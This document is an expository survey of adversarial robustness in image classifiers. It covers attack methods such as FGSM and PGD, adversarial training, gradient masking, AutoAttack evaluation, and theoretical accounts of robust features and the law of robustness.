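# How Adversarially Robust Neural Networks Differ from Standard Ones, and How the Differences Arise in Training

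## Adversarial attacks, adversarial training and the measurement of robustness

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training corrects the weights in many small steps, using example data. A network that classifies images can be very accurate on new photographs and still fail on altered copies that look the same to a person. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, produced such failures by searching for the barely visible change to an image that most increased a network's prediction error. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different images.

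An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a network's output wrong. A network is adversarially robust to the extent that its outputs stay correct under such perturbations. The usual way to make a network robust is adversarial training, which is training on adversarially perturbed inputs. A standard network is one trained only on clean inputs, and a robust network is one trained to withstand perturbations. The two can have the same architecture (the layout of their computations) and the same training images, and still differ in their weights, in the patterns they respond to and in what their inner layers compute. Most comparisons use image classifiers, very often on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as cat and truck.

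### What the attacker may do

A claim that a network is robust means little unless it specifies the attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask researchers to state a threat model for every proposed defence, specifying the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows and what the attacker may change. In most work on image classifiers, any wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker, who has complete knowledge of the network, including its weights (the "white-box" setting). The white-box assumption comes from cryptography, where a system is not considered secure if its security depends on keeping its design secret.

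The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest change an attacker may make to an image, as measured by a norm. The perturbation, δ (delta), lists the change to each colour value in the image. Its l-infinity norm is the largest entry, ignoring signs. Its l2 norm is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

The most common budget is 8/255 in the l-infinity norm. A digital image stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which software usually divides by 255 before passing them to the network. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker move each stored number by up to 8, so a red value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128. Each change is slight, but the attacker may change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image at once, raising some and lowering others. An l2 budget applies to the image as a whole. The usual l2 budget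 of 0.5, spread evenly, allows a change of about 2.3 per value on the 0–255 scale, though the attacker could also concentrate it on a few pixels. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses both budgets for CIFAR-10.

Some researchers object to this convention. Croce and colleagues say that the thresholds are small enough to leave the true class of the image unchanged. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, in effect reject that standard, because the original puzzle concerned changes nobody could see and the usual budgets have grown to allow clearly visible ones. Norm budgets also exclude many changes a real attacker could make, such as rotating the picture. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this but defend the budgets as a minimum test, since a network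 that fails against such limited changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones.

### Finding a perturbation: FGSM and PGD

Training a network and attacking it both use the gradient of the loss. The loss, $L(\theta, x, y)$, measures how badly a network with weights θ does on an input x whose correct label is y. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, while an attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the input to raise it. The attacker's gradient lists how fast the loss would rise as each colour value in the input increased, and computing it takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

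Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the simplest attack of this kind, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

The sign function keeps only whether each gradient entry is positive or negative, so every colour value moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss.

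Goodfellow and colleagues used a single weighted sum to explain why such small changes matter. If the sum has n inputs and its weights have average magnitude m, an attacker who moves every input by ε in the worst direction shifts the sum by εmn. The shift therefore grows with the size of the image, even when the change per pixel stays the same. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, an ε of 8/255 shifts the sum by about 96 times the average weight magnitude.

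FGSM is exact for a two-class linear model. The loss of a deep network curves, and the slope at the clean image can mislead a few units away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient before each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made this the standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. When training on CIFAR-10, they started from a random point within the budget and took seven steps, with a step size of 2 and a budget of 8, both on the 0–255 scale.

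In the earlier example, the red value of 120 may range from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 127 and the gradient for this value is positive there, the step moves it to 129 and the projection returns it to 128. (Values must also stay valid for an image, so one that began at 3 may fall to 0 but not to −5.) The attack updates the other 3,071 values at the same time, then computes a new gradient at the new image. If the sign for the red value has flipped, the next step moves it to 126. FGSM cannot make this kind of correction because it takes only one step. PGD-20 takes twenty such steps. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, for instance, runs PGD-20 from three random starts and keeps the worst result for each image.

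PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because the loss has many separate local maxima within the perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around individual images and found maxima that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture has held up fairly well for the networks they examined, but it fails badly for networks whose gradients carry no useful information.

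### The min-max objective and its cost

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues put the attacker inside the average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximization is the attack, which searches for the perturbation of a given image that most increases the loss under the current weights. The outer minimization is training, which searches for weights that keep the loss small even on images perturbed this way. In practice, each update runs PGD on a batch of images against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed copies. Some versions, including those of Goodfellow and colleagues and of Durgule, give the clean images half the weight in the loss.

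Adversarial training updates the weights using the gradient at the worst perturbation, but that perturbation changes whenever the weights do, so it is not obvious that the update reduces the worst-case loss. By Danskin's theorem, it does for a small enough step if the loss is smooth and the gradient is taken at the exact worst perturbation. For these networks, the loss is not perfectly smooth and the perturbation found is only approximately the worst. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on the observation that the loss on perturbed images still fell steadily.

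Most of the computation in adversarial training goes to the inner problem. Every PGD step needs a full forward and backward pass, which takes about as much computation as a weight update, and the attack has to be rerun for every update because the old perturbations were computed for the old weights. With K steps, an update therefore takes roughly K+1 times as much computation as a normal one. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that one architecture took 780 minutes to train on CIFAR-10 with standard training and 5,418 minutes with seven-step PGD. The standard network classified 95.01% of clean test images correctly and none under PGD-20, while the robust one classified 87.25% correctly on clean images and 45.84% under PGD-20. Later methods need less computation, but Johnson and Rim still describe the computation required, and not the lack of a defence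 that works, as the reason the problem of adversarial examples persists.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and gradient masking

Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. The word "every" causes the trouble. Croce and colleagues note that computing this exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which in practice rules it out for large ones. Researchers run an attack instead and count the images on which it fails. Since the attack may have missed something, the result is an upper bound on the true figure. (Certification methods prove lower bounds, which often fall far below it.)

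The bound is looser when the attack is weaker. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD with twenty. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the network's robustness by more than ten percentage points.

An attack can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. For example, multiplying a network's final scores by a large constant doesn't change the ranking of the classes, so the network makes the same decisions and the same adversarial perturbations still fool it. But the probability of the correct class now rounds to 1 and the gradient of the usual loss rounds to 0, so PGD has no gradient to guide its search. This is gradient masking, in which weak attacks fail although stronger ones still succeed. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble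 of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested one published defence that kept 89.48% accuracy under a gradient attack on the usual loss but 0% under a similar attack on a different loss.

Masking was common among early defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one year of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masking, using steps without a usable derivative, randomness or very long chains of computation. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Adversarial training with PGD withstood the attacks. Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of masking, such as one-step attacks doing better than multi-step ones, or an attack allowed to change images without limit still failing on some of them. Checking for these signs helps to detect masking but cannot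 rule it out. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object to using the list as proof that a defence is sound.

An attack's failure is evidence of robustness only if the attack would have succeeded against a vulnerable network. A weak attack may fail even against a vulnerable network, so testing a defence only with weak attacks does not show that it works. Carlini and colleagues ask for adaptive attacks, which the tester designs against the particular defence.

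Adaptive attacks take skill and are hard to compare across papers. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack as a common minimum. It is a fixed set of four attacks:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, on the usual loss
- the same method on a loss that does not change when someone rescales the scores
- an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer
- a random search that uses no gradients at all

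An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, and the tester has no settings to tune. Croce and Hein ran the set on 49 networks from published defences and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 of the networks. The robust accuracy of the defence by Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%.

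AutoAttack is slow, so current work tends to use a faster attack for checks during training and AutoAttack for the final evaluation. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), for example, uses PGD-10 after each pass through the training data to decide which copy of the weights to keep, and AutoAttack for the final score. Robust networks still have lower clean accuracy than standard ones. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard with standard networks of the same or a closely related architecture, and found that the robust models' clean accuracy was 7.59 points lower on average. The robust models averaged 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy, and the best reached 75.28% robust accuracy.

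### Layers, representations and features

Accuracy depends only on a network's outputs, so comparing how two networks work internally requires a few more terms. A network computes in stages called layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are called activations, and together they form that layer's representation of the input. The last layer of a classifier usually computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score.

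In this literature, "feature" can mean either a pattern in the input, such as a furry texture, or a direction in a layer's activations (a weighted combination of them). Both carry information the network can use. The second definition uses a direction rather than a single neuron because Szegedy and colleagues found that random combinations of neurons in the higher layers were as meaningful to a human inspector as individual neurons. They concluded that the information is in the space of activations as a whole.

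Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made the first meaning exact. Take a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

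It is a robust feature if a positive correlation remains after the attacker has done the worst possible thing to each input:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\inf_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature is non-robust if it passes the first test but the worst perturbations push its correlation with the label below zero.

A feature that is a weighted sum of colour values can correlate strongly with the label on clean images but lose that correlation under attack. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument implies that an l-infinity attacker with budget ε can lower the correlation by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose one feature puts a weight of size 0.01 on all 3,072 values and has a correlation of 0.9. At a budget of 8/255, the attacker can subtract 0.96, which leaves −0.06. Suppose another feature puts a weight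 of size 0.05 on only 100 values and has a correlation of 0.5. The attacker can subtract only 0.16, which leaves 0.34. Standard training favours the first feature because its loss depends only on the clean correlation, whereas adversarial training should favour the second. Whether a feature counts as robust also depends on the budget. At 2/255, the first feature would keep a correlation of 0.66 and count as robust.

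*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) had already drawn the distinction between robust and fragile features in a simplified setting. Ilyas and colleagues admit that a mixture of a robust feature and a fragile, useless one could technically count as a fragile but useful feature, which is not the intended meaning. In addition, some perturbations may exploit no useful feature at all. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights. Their share of all adversarial perturbations has to be measured experimentally.

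### Kinds of evidence

Proofs in simplified models can show that robust and standard networks must differ under stated assumptions, but they cannot show that real photographs meet those assumptions. Experiments with altered training data provide more direct evidence about causes. If a researcher removes certain patterns from the images and ordinary training then yields a robust network, those patterns caused at least part of the vulnerability. Small artificial networks give the experimenter even more control, because he or she decides which features exist and how many must share a neuron, but the results may not carry over to full-sized networks.

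Inspecting full-sized networks avoids that doubt, but any difference found between the weights or representations of trained robust and standard networks may be a by-product of adversarial training that contributes nothing to robustness. Measurements taken throughout training help, because a change that appears only after robustness has risen or collapsed cannot have caused the rise or collapse. Trials that compare training methods show whether a given change in method raises robust accuracy under a strong attack, but they often don't explain why.

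## What can be proved in simplified models

Nobody can yet prove much about a full-sized network trained on photographs. Researchers instead define a data distribution simple enough to write down in a few lines, pick a small network, and prove what training on that data does to the network. The result usually depends mainly on one assumption, which is worth identifying.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

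Tsipras and colleagues drew their distinction between robust and fragile features in a model with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input consists of d + 1 numbers:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

The first number is a strong feature, always +1 or −1, which matches the label with probability p (say, 95%). The other d numbers are weak features. Each is drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of η when the label is +1 or −η when it is −1, where η is small.

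Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time, so it is nearly useless by itself. The average of all 10,000 also has mean 0.03, but its standard deviation is only 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. To get the highest clean accuracy, a classifier should rely on this average and mostly ignore the strong feature.

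An attacker with an l-infinity budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. This moves the mean of their average from 0.03 to −0.03, so the average has the correct sign only 0.13% of the time. The same budget can move the strong feature from 1 to 0.94, which does not change its sign, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

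Could a cleverer classifier combine the two and get both kinds of accuracy? Tsipras and colleagues proved that it could not. If a classifier's clean error rate is at most e, its robust accuracy against a budget of 2η or more is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\, e$$

With p at 95%, this limit is 19e. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%.

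The reason is that the attack makes one class look exactly like the other. Take an input with label +1 whose strong feature is correctly +1. After the attack, its weak features have mean −0.03. A clean input with label −1 looks just the same when its strong feature happens to be wrong. The classifier cannot tell the two apart, so it gets the attacked input right only to the extent that it gets the clean one wrong. Clean inputs with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of the data, and a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can afford to fail on at most a fifth of them. It therefore withstands the attack on at most a fifth of the 95% of inputs whose strong feature is right, which gives 19%. (Making its errors elsewhere would only lower the figure.)

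A further theorem shows that training a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, to minimize the ordinary loss gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Minimizing the worst-case loss instead gives clean and robust accuracy of p, for any perturbation budget below 1. Adversarial training works here by discarding the weak features, which lowers clean accuracy because those features carried useful information.

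The trade-off depends on the strong feature sometimes being wrong, and would vanish if p were 1. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that they built the model so that no classifier is both robust and very accurate, and that even unlimited data would not help. Photographs are probably not like this, since people label most of them correctly and small perturbations hardly affect their judgment. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people do worse than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. The loss of clean accuracy in real robust networks fits the model, but it could also occur if a robust and accurate classifier exists and current training fails to find it.

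They also checked the model on a linear classifier that separates fives from sevens in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Standard training gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. Standard training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. This is decent evidence for the mechanism, though a linear classifier has no inner layers whose features could change.

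### Feature purification

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, studied data for which an accurate and robust network does exist, and proved that ordinary training misses it. Each input is a sum of a few patterns from a dictionary of d patterns, plus noise:

$$x = Mz + \xi$$

The columns of M are mutually perpendicular patterns, and each entry of z is the amount of one pattern in the input. Only about k of the d entries are non-zero, with k smaller than the square root of d. The label is the sign of ⟨w\*, z⟩, a weighted sum of the entries of z in which all patterns count about equally. Researchers have long used such "sparse coding" models for images and speech.

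A linear classifier for this data is fragile because an attacker can add a tiny amount of every pattern at once. An l2 perturbation of size about 1/√d is enough. A network can do better if its neurons use the ReLU function, which outputs zero for anything below a threshold. The neurons then ignore tiny amounts of absent patterns, so an attacker can exploit only the k patterns in the input, and the network withstands perturbations of size up to about 1/√k. With d = 10,000 patterns and k = 30 in each input, the sizes are about 0.01 for the linear classifier and 0.18 for the network, ignoring constant factors.

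Clean training of a two-layer ReLU network gets most of the way there. Small accidents of the random starting weights settle which pattern each successful neuron comes to detect. But the neuron ends up with something extra:

$$w_i \approx \underbrace{\Theta(1)\, M_j}_{\text{pure feature}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j' \neq j} \Theta\!\left(\tfrac{k}{d}\right) w^\star_{j'} M_{j'}}_{\text{dense mixture}}$$

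(Θ omits constant factors.) The first term is the neuron's own pattern. The second term, which Allen-Zhu and Li call the dense mixture, is a small amount of every other pattern.

In the example with 10,000 patterns, the neuron gives each stray pattern a weight of about 0.003, compared with 1 for its own pattern. A clean input of length 1 contains about 30 patterns, whose contributions through the mixture partly cancel, so the mixture typically changes the neuron's input by about 0.003. A perturbation of length 1 in the direction of the mixture would change it by 0.3, a hundred times as much. Every neuron contains nearly the same mixture, so these changes add up across the active neurons in the output. Clean accuracy therefore stays close to perfect while robust accuracy falls close to zero.

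Gradient descent adds the mixture because no training example pushes a neuron's weights away from it. A gradient step moves the weights towards the inputs that activate the neuron, each multiplied by its label y. Along Mw\*, the sum of all patterns weighted by their effect on the label, each input moves the weights in proportion to y⟨w\*, z⟩, which is never negative because y is the sign of ⟨w\*, z⟩. The mixture therefore builds up step by step although it does not help the finished network, and it would do so even if training began from pure features. Clean training does not remove the mixture because it barely changes the neuron's response to clean inputs, so removing it would barely reduce the loss.

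More data does not help, since Allen-Zhu and Li proved the result for unlimited training examples and very long training, with a penalty on large weights. One perturbation often fools several independently trained networks, and Allen-Zhu and Li suggest this is because the direction of the mixture depends on the data and not on the random initial weights.

Adversarial training uses inputs that contain the mixture direction, so the mixture now raises the loss and training shrinks it. Training the clean-trained network further with a simple one-step gradient attack yields near-perfect robust accuracy against every perturbation within a radius of nearly 1/√k. The total change in the weights is vanishingly small relative to the weights. On this account, adversarial training corrects a small part of each feature the network already had, rather than finding new robust features or discarding fragile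 ones.

Allen-Zhu and Li also proved that some simpler models cannot be robust on this kind of data, however they are trained. Linear classifiers, low-degree polynomials and networks whose features stay fixed at their random initialization cannot zero out small signals, so their robust error is about one half or more, no better than guessing.

Allen-Zhu and Li ran the check on a real network, the 34-layer image classifier ResNet-34, using CIFAR-10. They trained the network adversarially, froze the layers below a chosen one, and reset the remaining layers to random weights. They then trained the reset layers, first on clean images and then on perturbed ones. After the clean stage, the network had more than 80% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, even though the frozen layers still had robust weights. After the adversarial stage, it had more than 65% clean accuracy and 42% robust accuracy.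 They report that, for most neurons, the weights before and after the adversarial stage pointed in similar directions (a cosine of around 0.8 or more), and both were nearly unrelated to the random initial weights.

This is suggestive but limited support for the theorem. At a cosine of 0.8, 36% of the squared length of the new weights is orthogonal to the old weights, which is more than the vanishing change in the theorem. Allen-Zhu and Li also stopped the adversarial stage as soon as accuracy matched that of the original robust network, because longer training could change individual neurons too much. Stopping then may account for some of the similarity. The 42% figure comes from an attack with only four steps, and a stronger attack would probably lower it.

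A more direct test of the "dense" part of the theory also supported it. Allen-Zhu and Li rebuilt adversarial perturbations from the features of robust networks. Perturbations that fooled clean-trained networks needed many features at once, while those that fooled robust networks needed fewer and looked more like real images.

The proof depends on sparsity. If inputs contained most of the patterns, the mixture would show up in clean data and clean training would correct it. Allen-Zhu and Li note that for some other data, such as well-behaved mixtures of Gaussians with linear labels, plain gradient descent reaches the best possible robust accuracy. Real images have much structure besides sparsity. The network in the proof also has only two layers, the researchers raise its thresholds by hand on a fixed schedule, and adversarial training begins from clean-trained weights. In practice it usually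 begins from random weights, although on ResNet-34 the two starting points gave almost the same accuracies.

### Which feature grows first

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, followed both kinds of training from a random start. Their images consist of patches. Each class has a robust feature u and a non-robust feature v, and every patch contains one of them plus noise. The robust feature is strong but appears in few patches, like the ears of a cat. The non-robust feature is faint but appears in most of them, like a texture blended into the background. A two-layer convolutional network, which applies the same weights to every patch, learns weights of the form

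$$w \approx A\,u + B\,v + \text{noise}$$

The whole analysis tracks the two coefficients A and B. If either grows large enough, the network classifies clean images correctly, but it is robust only if A dominates. Both a robust and a non-robust solution therefore minimize the ordinary loss.

Near the random start, both coefficients are tiny and the network's activation function is roughly cubic. Each step of standard training then changes them approximately as follows, where α and β are the strengths of the robust and non-robust features in a patch and c is a small constant:

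$$A \leftarrow A + c\,A^2 \sum \alpha^3 \qquad\quad B \leftarrow B + c\,B^2 \sum \beta^3$$

The sums run over the patches that contain the feature. In the simulation by Li and Li, one patch had a robust feature of strength 2 and fifteen patches had non-robust features of strength 1, so the sums are 8 and 15. This ratio of less than two to one is enough for B to grow much larger than A, because the growth rate rises with the square of the coefficient. If A and B start out equal, A has only about doubled by the time B becomes large. The network then classifies the training images correctly, the loss is close to zero and there is hardly any gradient left to make A grow.

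Adversarial training multiplies each growth term by a further factor:

$$\left(1 - \min\{\varepsilon/\alpha,\; s_A\}\right)^3 \ \text{for } A \qquad\quad \left(1 - \min\{\varepsilon/\beta,\; s_B\}\right)^3 \ \text{for } B$$

The quantities s_A and s_B measure how strongly the attack targets each feature. They start near zero and rise as the network comes to rely on the feature. Adversarial training therefore resembles standard training at first, and B grows. As s_B approaches 1, the factor for B approaches zero and B stops growing, because the attack budget is large enough to erase this non-robust feature. The budget cannot erase the robust feature, A. In the simulation, ε was 1.2 and A had strength 2, so the attack could remove at most 60% of A. By this formula, A always keeps at least 6.4% of its normal growth rate, and it eventually overtakes B.

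The simulation showed the two phases clearly. Until about epoch 150 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the adversarially trained network had perfect clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy. After that, the non-robust coefficient levelled off while the robust coefficient and robust accuracy rose together.

Li and Li looked for the same pattern in deep networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They could not measure A and B directly in these networks, so as stand-ins for the two kinds of feature they used images reconstructed from the inner representations of a standard and a robust network. Standard training mostly raised accuracy on the images from the standard network, while adversarial training limited that gain and raised accuracy on the images from the robust network. The result agrees with the theory, but the test is somewhat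 circular. It labels whatever a standard network represents as non-robust, so one would expect another standard network to do well on those images.

The result depends on the robust feature having the smaller sum, 8 compared with 15. If it had the larger sum, standard training would favour it and the network would be robust without any attack in training. Nobody has measured these sums for photographs, and it isn't clear how to, since real features are not one fixed vector per class. The proof also covers only two-layer networks and a one-step attack.

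This account conflicts with feature purification on one point. In Li and Li's model, a standard network's weights lie mostly along v and a robust network's mostly along u, which is perpendicular to v. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, the weights before and after adversarial training are nearly parallel. Each result follows from its model's assumptions, so only measurements on real networks can show which describes them better. The ResNet-34 cosines favour purification, subject to the doubts about when training stopped.

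### Three regimes in a simplified transformer

The proofs so far concern networks that either treat every patch the same way or do not divide the image into patches. Vision transformers also divide an image into patches, called tokens, but they compute attention weights that set how much each token contributes to the representation of every other token. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) analysed adversarial training for a simplified version with one attention layer followed by a fixed linear output.

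In their data, one token contains a signal vector μ that depends on the class, and the other tokens are pure noise. Two quantities matter besides the number N of training examples: the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the length of μ with the typical length of a noise token, and the budget τ, which limits how far the attacker may move each token. There are three regimes:

| Budget per token | What training does | Outcome |
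|---|---|---|
| Below about ‖μ‖ / log(hidden width) | Attention learns to pick out the signal, much as in clean training | Low robust test error if N·SNR² exceeds a constant |
| Above that, but below about ‖μ‖ | Attention weights stay nearly uniform, so the network acts as a linear model | Low robust test error, but only with a stronger signal or more data, and slower training |
| ‖μ‖ or more | The attacker can erase the signal | At least 25% robust error for any classifier |

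In the middle regime, the perturbation cancels the difference between the updates for signal and noise tokens, so attention never learns to weight signal tokens more heavily and the network averages all the tokens. Training takes longer by a factor equal to the number of tokens, and the required N·SNR² grows as the target training loss shrinks.

In the first two regimes the network fits its training data almost perfectly, even under attack, and still does well on new data, a combination known as benign overfitting. Zhang and colleagues bounded the robust test error by

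$$\exp\!\left(-C\, d\, \mathrm{SNR}^2 \left(1 - \frac{\tau}{\|\mu\|}\right)^{2}\right)$$

where d is the number of entries in a token and C is a constant. Setting τ to zero gives the bound for clean error. A budget of half the signal's length cuts the exponent to a quarter, so where the clean bound is one in a hundred million, the robust bound is only one in a hundred.

In experiments on synthetic data with 2 to 22 training examples, accuracy was high where N·SNR² was large and low where it was small, matching the predicted boundary. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern on real images with added noise, including with a realistic transformer.

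The theorem requires the number of entries per token to exceed the square of the number of training examples, multiplied by further factors. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that would mean tokens with billions of entries, while a whole image has 3,072. With so many dimensions, the noise in different examples is nearly perpendicular, and the network can memorize it without harming its answers on new data. Real adversarial training, by contrast, often overfits, so that robust accuracy falls on test images as it rises on training images. The collapse of attention into plain averaging may be more relevant in practice, but the theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so it does not give the perturbation budget at which this would happen in a real transformer.

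### The law of robustness

The proofs above concern what training finds. A separate line of work asks whether a network of a given size can be robust at all, whatever the training method. It measures robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L for which

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\| \quad \text{for all inputs } x, x'$$

The output of a function with a small L cannot change quickly. Changing it from +1 to −1 takes a perturbation of l2 length at least 2/L.

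Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that smoothness requires many parameters. Let n be the number of training examples, d the dimension of the inputs and p the number of parameters (no longer the probability from the first model). If a network fits noisy labels more closely than the noise level, then, apart from logarithmic factors and a factor for how closely it fits,

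$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Fitting n examples takes about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd, where d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million if d is taken literally as 3,072. A network with 1.5 million parameters that fits these examples would then have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 10, on inputs scaled to length 1.

The proof starts with a single function f, chosen before the data. Suppose that the labels are random, +1 or −1. In many high-dimensional distributions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, so f can hardly be near +1 on one large set of inputs and near −1 on another. The probability that it fits all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent many functions, but for this purpose only about exp(p) of them differ noticeably. The chance that at least one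 of them fits is therefore at most about

$$\exp\!\left(p - \frac{nd}{L^2}\right)$$

which is tiny unless p is at least nd/L². Rearranging gives the law. Bubeck and Sellke also showed that it is close to the best possible, because a function that stores all the training examples and places a smooth bump at each one needs only n(d + 1) parameters.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with MNIST experiments by Mądry and colleagues, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. The law predicts that 1 to 10 million parameters are needed if the images effectively vary in 15 to 150 dimensions instead of 784. For ImageNet, a dataset of about 14 million larger photographs, Bubeck and Sellke guessed that good robust models would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The robust networks of the time had fewer than a billion. These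 comparisons are highly speculative, as Bubeck and Sellke say, because the predicted number of parameters is proportional to the effective dimension, so a tenfold change in that estimate changes the prediction tenfold.

The law differs from measured robust accuracy in several ways. It concerns the network's steepest slope anywhere, which may be far from any real image. It uses the l2 norm, while most experiments use l-infinity. It also assumes noisy labels, because without noise a small, smooth network might be perfectly accurate, but most photographs have a fairly clear label. The law does not apply to a network that stops training once its error reaches the noise level. Above all, the law gives a necessary condition for robustness, and a large network can meet it without being robust. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) cites a 2023 proof by Bombari and colleagues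 that random-feature models, which train only their last layer, are non-robust at any size.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, the property that smooth functions are nearly constant over most of the data. This holds for Gaussian data and for points spread evenly over a sphere, but nobody knows how well it holds for photographs. Peter showed that a weaker property suffices, in which the probability of large deviations shrinks exponentially instead of at the faster Gaussian rate. The original bound then still holds as long as Q, roughly the parameter count times a logarithm, is at most 61 times the number of examples.

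That condition fails in the case of most interest, where a network has the d parameters per example that smooth fitting is supposed to need. When it fails, Peter's general bound guarantees only that a smooth fit needs at least about n√d parameters. For CIFAR-10, that is about 3 million parameters instead of 154 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. Peter also constructed data for which this weaker bound cannot be improved much, but only for values of Q hundreds of millions of times larger than n.

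*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption and proves a much weaker bound for any data confined to a bounded region. In this bound, L grows like n^(1/d). For 50,000 images of 3,072 dimensions, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so the bound hardly changes with the amount of data.

Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to robust generalization, meaning whether low robust error on training data carries over to new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, took up the question for squared loss. Their first step is simple. If a function has Lipschitz constant L, a perturbation of length ρ can change its output by at most Lρ, so its robust training loss is at most

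$$\left(\sqrt{\text{clean training loss}} + L\rho\right)^2$$

The loss on new data cannot fall below the noise level. Suppose the noise level is 0.25, the clean training loss is 0.04 and Lρ is 0.1. The robust training loss is then at most 0.09 and the robust test loss is at least 0.25, so the gap is at least 0.16. A smooth function that fits noise therefore has a low loss under attack on its training data but still does badly on new data. Smoothness makes the gap larger here because it keeps the training loss low under attack.

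More and colleagues used this gap to derive lower bounds on L. For the class of all smooth functions, the bound again grew like n^(1/d). For functions with small robust loss, it also depended on the perturbation radius and the size of that loss. But this second bound is meaningful only if the training loss is below the noise level by more than a constant times n^(−1/d). For CIFAR-10, n^(−1/d) is 0.996 and the noise level is at most 1, so the condition probably fails for images of ordinary size. Neither bound depends on the number of parameters. That dependence would require a further assumption about the data, such as isoperimetry.

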